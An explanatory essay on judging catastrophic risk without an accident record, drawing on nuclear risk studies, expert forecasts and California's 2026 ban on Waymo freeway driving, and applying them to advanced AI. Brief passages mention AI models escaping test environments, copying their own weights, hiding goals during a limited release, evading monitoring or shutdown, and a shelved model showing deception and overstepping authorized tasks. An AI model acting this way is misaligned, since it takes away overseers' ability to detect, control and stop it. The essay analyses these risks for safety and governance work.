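Nuclear power has the longest record of checking such calculations against events. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, a study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen that used event trees to estimate the risk from two American reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and said it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

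In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so Rasmussen's estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt that early.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, they should have had about one. They have had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With one expected, the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is low but plausible. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, which makes five in all, and the chance of five or more is only 0.4%. Whether the record refutes the estimate therefore depends largely on whether Fukushima counts as one event or three. All three reactors there melted because the same tsunami cut off the power they needed for cooling.

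Rasmussen had not studied Soviet reactors or reactors on the Japanese coast. American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and his figure implies a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The record therefore doesn't show that his estimate was wrong for the two plants he studied, though it does show that the estimate was a poor guide to reactors worldwide.

### When a near miss is informative

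After the 1978 review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a program to study precursors at American reactors. For each event, analysts mark the failed safeguards on the event tree and calculate the probability that the rest would have failed too, damaging the core. The program counts an event as a precursor if that probability was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

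Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the operating time gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose that reactors run for a total of 500 years without a melt. In that time, one event has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a melt, and five others each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The probabilities add up to 0.025 over 500 reactor-years, or one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the 3/N rule, the absence of melts would show only that the rate was below about one in 167 reactor-years.

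The program's first report, in 1982, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times Rasmussen's figure. Three Mile Island accounted for much of the total. Even at the lower rate, American reactors should have had about eight more cases since then, and they have had none. The estimate was probably too high, but operators also changed their equipment and training after 1979, partly because of what they had learned from the accident and its precursors.

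A precursor to the Three Mile Island accident occurred in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at nearly full power. The operators there took more than two hours to find the open valve.

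Davis-Besse was informative because it shared the causal path of the later accident. Engineers would have learned almost nothing about the chance of a meltdown from a thousand workers falling off ladders at the same plant, even though each fall would also have been a safety incident. They also knew what else had to go wrong after the valve stuck for the core to melt, so they could estimate the probability of those remaining steps.

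AI incidents vary in the same way. A chatbot inventing a legal citation isn't a step toward losing control of an AI system, however often it happens. The recent escapes from test environments are much closer, since a model trying to take over would probably have to do something similar. But it is much harder to estimate how close those escapes came to catastrophe than it is for a stuck valve, because a model can plan, and the danger depends on what it would have tried next.

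### Where the numbers for AI come from

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to advanced AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Under its approach, assessors work through possible paths to harm, place each one in a band of likelihood and severity, and record their evidence and assumptions.

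SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has come closer to numerical estimates. In a 2025 pilot study, its researchers showed experts the results of a cybersecurity benchmark and asked them to estimate how much a model with those results would help an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from later that year, divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

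Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start because they already happen, so some of the baseline figures come from data. Estimates of AI's effect on each step come mostly from judgment. SaferAI collected estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts, then combined them by simulation. Breaking a judgment into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the estimates are still judgments rather than measurements. If the probabilities for ten steps are each twice what they should be, their product is about a thousand times too high.

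### Asking experts

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Researchers can check this for forecasts of elections or rain. Checking whether events that experts call 1 in 1,000 are that rare would take several thousand such forecasts, and nobody can collect even one result for the end of the world.

The space shuttle is a rare case in which experts' estimates of a disaster can be compared with what happened. After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate. If the managers had been right, the chance of two losses would have been about one in a million.

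*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to *Challenger*. It argues that nobody had large statistical trials in either case, and that decision-makers must use rough, contested expert estimates because they have nothing better. This seems right, but the shuttle's engineers also had evidence from earlier flights, which had come back with damage to the rubber seals in their booster rockets. The failure of one of those seals destroyed *Challenger*. AI researchers have much less evidence of that kind, and their estimates differ as a result.

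In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments but hardly moved closer together. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

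A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right. The superforecasters in that tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but forecasters who made that mistake could still be right that AI won't kill everyone.

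Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5% for the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but 10% for the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Many of the researchers had probably never worked out a number before being asked.

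Combining the answers doesn't remove the disagreement. If one expert says 90% and another says 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is 45%, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is just under 1%. Respectable arguments support both methods, but a government would act very differently on 45% than on 1%. The range of the estimates is more informative than any single number from the middle.

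### When the argument itself is wrong

A very small probability from a calculation is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving the risk of a disaster really gives the risk if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

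Suppose a report's estimate of a risk is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, in which the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and still get a total of about 1 in a million.

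A much smaller probability inside the argument barely changes the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Using that number instead of 1 in a billion in the example above would lower the total by about 0.01%.

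Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals examined papers as closely as the top ones do. Hospital staff make dosing errors in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. A safety argument for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to arrive at a risk estimate below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one.

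The Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, shows that excellent scientists can miss a flaw of this kind. Ord and colleagues give the prediction as a range of 4 to 8 megatons, so the yield was almost twice the top of the range. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the lithium reaction that supplied much of the energy. Measuring everything in the model more precisely could have narrowed their range, but it would only have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

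If an argument for an estimated risk of 30% is mistaken, the true risk could be higher or lower. But almost any mistake in an argument for 1 in a billion would make the true risk higher, because it could hardly be lower. Correcting for possible mistakes therefore matters much more for a developer claiming that its AI is extremely safe than for a critic claiming that it is quite dangerous.

Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has described how it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. But many researchers have described how AI could cause a disaster.

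A second, independent argument for safety lowers the estimated risk. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the first example, the total risk would then fall from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, so existing evidence from cosmic rays would apply to them. It also argued that even neutral, stable black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments about AI are harder to keep independent, since many of them rely on the same tests of the same model.

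Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether an estimate correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. The event tree for stolen weights predicts one escape in a thousand years, which nobody can check. But it also predicts that each year the network will block about one transfer that the monitor missed. If the tree were right, the company would have less than a 1 in 250 chance of seeing five or more of these blocked transfers in the first year. Seeing that many would be strong evidence against the tree, and the company could get it without losing a copy of the weights.

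## Which automated-vehicle practices still work

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into closed construction lanes. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in these incidents, and its crash record showed 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. The DMV acted on a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm even if it has not yet done so.

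Regulators and companies already use several practices to act on automated-vehicle hazards without needing a record of accidents. The same practices might work against an AI catastrophe that has never happened, but each depends on some condition that may not hold for AI.

### From Phoenix to the freeway ban

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized closures and responded to them.

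On May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

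The recall Waymo filed with NHTSA on June 17 covered 3,871 cars. In that filing, Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect and said it would report on a remedy later. By June 29 it had installed new software on all its driverless cars to help them recognize construction zones and slow down in them. It began returning cars to freeways on June 25 and to Bay Area freeways around the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

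The new software didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

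The DMV issued its order two days later. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman cited "recurring incursions" into zones with construction workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. He said the incursions had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It went further than the order required by pausing driverless freeway rides in every city, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19 it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars. It was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

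### What the crash record leaves out

Waymo's 95% figure comes from a comparison with human drivers that excludes freeways, so the crash record and the DMV's order don't contradict each other.

The lack of collisions was weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. Even if one in four such incidents ended in a collision, there would be about a 4% chance of seeing none in eleven. A collision at freeway speed could kill several construction workers, so a regulator that waited for enough collisions to measure a rate would risk deaths before it acted.

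Waymo said in May that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). At that rate, the thirteen incidents from April 11 to May 18 were about one in every 29,000 trips through a construction zone. The rate on freeways was probably much higher, because all thirteen incidents happened on freeways and the 10,000 presumably includes roadworks on city streets.

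The incidents also came in clusters. Thirteen in 38 days averages about one every three days. If they were independent, the chance of seven or more on a given day would be about 1 in 12 million. A shared fault is a much better explanation. Waymo's list for the November recall starts on October 1. If it is complete, the cars went through August and September without entering a closed lane, then had eleven incidents in 40 days. Anyone who judged the June fix by its first two months would have thought it worked.

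Koopman and Widen argued in 2024 that a lower net casualty rate is only one of the things that safety requires, partly because the total can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 10 people in cars and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but twice as many pedestrians would die.

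Nothing suggests that Waymo has done this to pedestrians in general. According to Sataua, the company reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. But freeway construction crews are such a small group that a large increase in their risk would barely change citywide figures.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a computer driver should owe other people the same care as a human driver. A person who speeds through a closed lane has driven negligently even if he hits nobody, and his years of safe driving don't excuse it. Similarly, American recall law requires a manufacturer to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if the car is safer than average in every other way.

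Comparison with human drivers remains the best way to tell whether an automated-vehicle service reduces ordinary crashes. An AI developer could also use this method for common errors, such as wrong medical advice. The method can't be used for a catastrophe, because there are no events to count and no human benchmark for a system that runs as a million identical copies.

### Safety arguments that outsiders check

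A company can also write down why it believes its system is safe and let outsiders look for mistakes. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles that Koopman helped write, calls for a structured argument of this kind and an independent assessment. A company that claims its cars will stay out of closed lanes would have to support the claim with evidence about cones, signs and police vehicles, ideally before its cars encountered any of them on a freeway.

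The argument depends on good evidence and good reviewers. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman points out that construction zones were the third problem, after stopped school buses and flooded roads, for which Waymo had announced a quick fix, kept driving, and then had more incidents. In the flooding case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down for deep water but not stop. Koopman thinks this record casts doubt on how Waymo checks its fixes. He wrote this in June, before the software remedy for construction zones also failed.

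An outside reviewer might have caught the weakness by asking how Waymo had tested that remedy. The DMV is now asking for similar evidence. Before freeways reopen to its cars, Waymo must show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not set a deadline or announced a numerical standard.

Review doesn't need any accidents, so it is one of the few practices that can address all four features of the feared AI catastrophe. A reviewer can ask what would make every copy fail at once, or what the worst outcome would be, before either has happened. Review can also reduce the chance that the argument itself is wrong. In the earlier example of a report whose possible flaws raised the total risk to about 1 in 100,000, a reviewer who caught nine flaws in ten would reduce that risk to about 1 in a million.

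But a reviewer can't supply evidence that nobody has. METR could tell Anthropic that its argument about misalignment was inadequate, but METR had no test that would have settled the question.

### Limits on where a system may run

An automated car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Limiting this domain can remove a danger even if no one knows how often that danger would cause a crash. For example, engineers can prevent the car from hitting freeway construction crews by keeping it off freeways.

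The limit has to be one that the car can follow. After the April incidents, Waymo tried to keep its cars out of freeway closures while letting them use the rest of the freeway. That requires up-to-date knowledge of every closure, and on May 18 the cars drove between the cones. Koopman concludes that such restrictions are hard to make work because unforeseen situations keep arising. Banning all freeway driving rules out more trips but requires much less knowledge, because freeways, unlike closures, stay in the same place. Even this simpler limit can fail. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101.

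California's April 2026 rules also let local emergency officials temporarily declare an area off limits to automated vehicles, and any already inside must leave, according to Sierra Daily News. But an emergency can force a vehicle out of its normal domain. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says police may have to send automated trucks off a closed freeway onto roads their makers hadn't planned for.

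Limits are especially valuable when losses have no natural ceiling, because they can provide one. An AI model with no access to laboratory equipment or outside networks can do less damage whatever its goals are, and so can a million copies together if they have the same restriction. As long as the restriction holds, it also helps against failures that no test has revealed.

A car doesn't look for ways around a freeway ban, but AI models have recently escaped from their testing environments. A developer therefore has to show that a capable model can't get past the limits on its use, including by persuading a person to remove them. Developers also face commercial pressure not to impose limits, since customers usually pay for a general-purpose model because it can do many things in many places.

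### Growing slowly

Automated-vehicle companies usually start with a few cars in easy conditions and add more as they learn. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion as a series of steps that includes closed courses and phased testing on public roads. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), California now requires companies to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to offer a service.

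Driving 50,000 miles provides very little statistical evidence of safety. By the 3/N rule, a car that drove that far without an injury crash could still have a rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark that Waymo uses. The requirement can therefore screen out only very bad drivers. Most of the protection comes from watching the fleet as it grows and stopping if something goes wrong.

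How well this works depends on how soon the harm becomes visible. Suppose a fleet starts with 100 cars and doubles every month, and a hidden defect causes one injury for every 1,000 months that a car is in service. After four months the cars have been in service for 1,500 months in total, and the company can expect one or two injuries. If it notices them and stops, few people are hurt. If each injury takes another six months to be noticed, the fleet will have grown to 51,200 cars, and the defect will have caused about 100 injuries.

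AI harms can easily take that long. If a model helped someone develop a biological weapon, months might pass between the conversation and the attack. A model with hidden goals could behave well throughout a limited release. Slow growth can only delay an irreversible catastrophe, because the first one would leave no chance to fix the system.

Exposure also has to be reversible. A robotaxi company can take its cars off the road. An AI company can likewise withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies people have made.

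Staggered software updates are a smaller version of the same practice. They limit correlated failures, but only if the fault appears during the trial. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers Waymo software released on August 20, 2025 and replaced on November 5. The first event in its chronology came on September 22, 33 days after the release, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. A month's trial on 1% of the cars would probably have missed the fault.

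A quick update doesn't guarantee that the problem is fixed either. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal.

### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to file the crash reports that Waymo and IIHS both used. The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require them to report a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything.

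The public learned about the closed lanes from passengers' videos and from Waymo's recall filings. Koopman asks whether Waymo has handled other problems with a quick fix, without a news story or a recall. Nobody outside the company can answer that from crash reports. California's new rules require broader data reporting, which should help.

The closed-lane incidents were clearly precursors to a fatal crash. Only a worker or a parked truck in the wrong place was missing.

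AI developers now have reporting duties as well, but the rules differ on which incidents they must report. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights qualifies as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. To count as serious, an incident mostly has to cause actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including cases in which a model copies its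 own weights out of the company's control. A successful escape of that kind would be reportable in Europe even if it hurt nobody and involved no deception.

The deadlines matter because a report is useful only if it arrives while someone can still act on it. The DMV issued its freeway order six days after the closure incident near Burlingame. With a 15-day deadline like California's for AI, the report of that incident could have arrived nine days after the order. A few days may be enough for an agency to respond to a model that has escaped and done nothing else, but they wouldn't be enough if the model were already copying itself to other computers.

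Other researchers can learn from the crash reports because NHTSA publishes them individually. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymous yearly summary of AI incidents. Keeping some details secret makes sense, since a description of how a model got around its controls might help somebody repeat it. But IIHS used the individual crash reports to check the count, and an outside group couldn't do that with a summary.

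Developers can also report only what they notice, so actions that a model hides well go unreported. If the number of reports rises, models may be misbehaving more often, or monitoring may have improved.

### The power to suspend

California's DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit without first showing that its cars crash more often than human drivers do. It used this power against Cruise in October 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to a California State Assembly background paper, Cruise lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing. It later gave up on robotaxis.

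The order against Waymo was much narrower, and its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. A regulator that can impose a narrow restriction instead of a full suspension is more likely to act early, when incomplete evidence would make a full suspension hard to justify.

The power to suspend automated vehicles is effective against a correlated fault, because one order can cover every car. But it depends on a warning before the harm, an agency willing to act on that warning, and a system that people can still stop. For a one-shot catastrophe, the warning and the suspension must both come before the first real accident.

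Few governments have a comparable power over AI. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The California governor's office has only recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. The company that built a model therefore usually decides whether to hold it back.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI made the decision without waiting for the model to harm a customer or needing to know how often it would.

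This is the closest AI counterpart to the freeway order, but OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. In the freeway case, the DMV overruled a company that had decided its cars were ready. If OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 Astra good enough, it would not have needed an outside agency's approval. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where it might help to build the next one.

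The decision also depended on the tests catching the problem. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a company's tests, and the company discards each model that fails and tries again. If the next ten versions are all dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Fixing the underlying fault avoids this problem, but only training models to do better on the tests makes it worse. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had a low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests. This is encouraging because Gray Swan is an outside company and used private questions.

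### When stopping is the danger

Almost every automated car has a way to stop itself when it can't continue safely. When a sensor fails on a single car, stopping is usually right, though the Cruise accident shows that even one car can do harm while trying to reach a safe position.

The risk grows when many cars stop together, as they did in Wuhan. On a three-lane road, one stopped car leaves two lanes open. If five cars stop on the same stretch, each in a randomly chosen lane, they have a 62% chance of blocking all three lanes, and ten cars have a 95% chance. An ambulance could get past one stopped car but would probably have to turn around if it met ten.

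A company can reduce the danger by giving its cars somewhere better to stop, or by letting them drive slowly to the roadside without outside help. It can also test what happens when the whole fleet stops.

Switching off an AI model can also cause harm. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on one model, its developer might hesitate to shut it down even with good evidence that it was dangerous. Those organizations would need a fallback that didn't rely on the same model, and they would need to practice using that fallback.

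Stopping a car also works better than shutting down an AI model, because the car stays stopped. Turning off a developer's computers doesn't affect a copy of the model that has already reached someone else's computers, or a pathogen that the model has helped somebody make. The developer has to shut the model down before either happens, and a model that acts to avoid shutdown may hide the signs that would prompt it.

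The table gives a judgment of how far each practice still helps when a failure has each of the four features.

| Practice | What it needs | Correlated | No practical ceiling | Irreversible | Unlike the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with human drivers | Many separate, limited crashes and a stable system | No | No | No | No |
| Safety argument with outside review | Good evidence and reviewers able to find flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
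| Limits on where it runs | A boundary the system can't cross | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the boundary holds |
| Gradual growth | Early harm that people can see and reverse | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Staggered updates | A fault that appears during the trial | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reporting harmless incidents | Incidents that resemble the disaster and that people notice | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they come first | Partly |
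| Power to suspend | A warning and a system that people can still stop | Yes | If early enough | If early enough | Partly |
| Safe stop | Stopping that is possible and does little harm | Can make it worse | If early enough | If early enough | Partly |

### The cost of acting without a rate

Critics of this approach worry that a regulator who acts on hazards can always find one, and may block a technology that saves lives if nobody has to weigh the hazard against the benefits. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves estimated that introducing automated cars when they were only 10% safer than human drivers would save more lives over time than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In some of their scenarios, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

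Rough numbers for the freeway order show how hard the weighing can be. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles on city streets than human drivers do. If the reduction is the same on freeways and Waymo drove a million freeway miles a week, a figure chosen only for illustration, its cars would have prevented about one serious crash over the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. They also had eleven closed-lane incidents in that time. If more than about one in ten such incidents would lead to a serious crash, the freeway service was doing more harm than good. None of the eleven led to a serious crash, but there would be a 31% chance of that even at a rate of exactly one in ten, so the record doesn't show that the true rate is lower.

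The reduction is probably smaller than that, since people crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. But the calculation supports part of the critics' case. The ban may lead to more injuries, and the people injured won't know that a robotaxi might have prevented the crash.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, thinks the public's expectations are part of the problem. He told Sataua that people expect automated cars to work perfectly, and that they shouldn't. He still thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers for companies to expand.

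A regulator can make a restriction less burdensome by limiting it to the dangerous use and saying what would end it. The DMV restricted only the dangerous use and named the abilities that Waymo must demonstrate, but it didn't say how much evidence it wanted. The order would be easier to defend if it did, because without a standard a temporary restriction can last indefinitely. Waymo can still test on freeways with a person at the wheel, so the ban doesn't prevent it from fixing the fault.

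The critics' argument is weaker for an AI system that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Kalra and Groves could favor introducing automated cars early because the cars would improve with experience and injure far fewer people than they saved. That comparison depends on knowing roughly how bad the early accidents could be. If nobody can rule out a catastrophe, a few months' delay may do much less harm than the mistake it prevents, though it still does some harm if the model would have helped to find new medicines. A ban would give up those benefits permanently, so it needs a stronger case than a pause that people can lift when the evidence improves.
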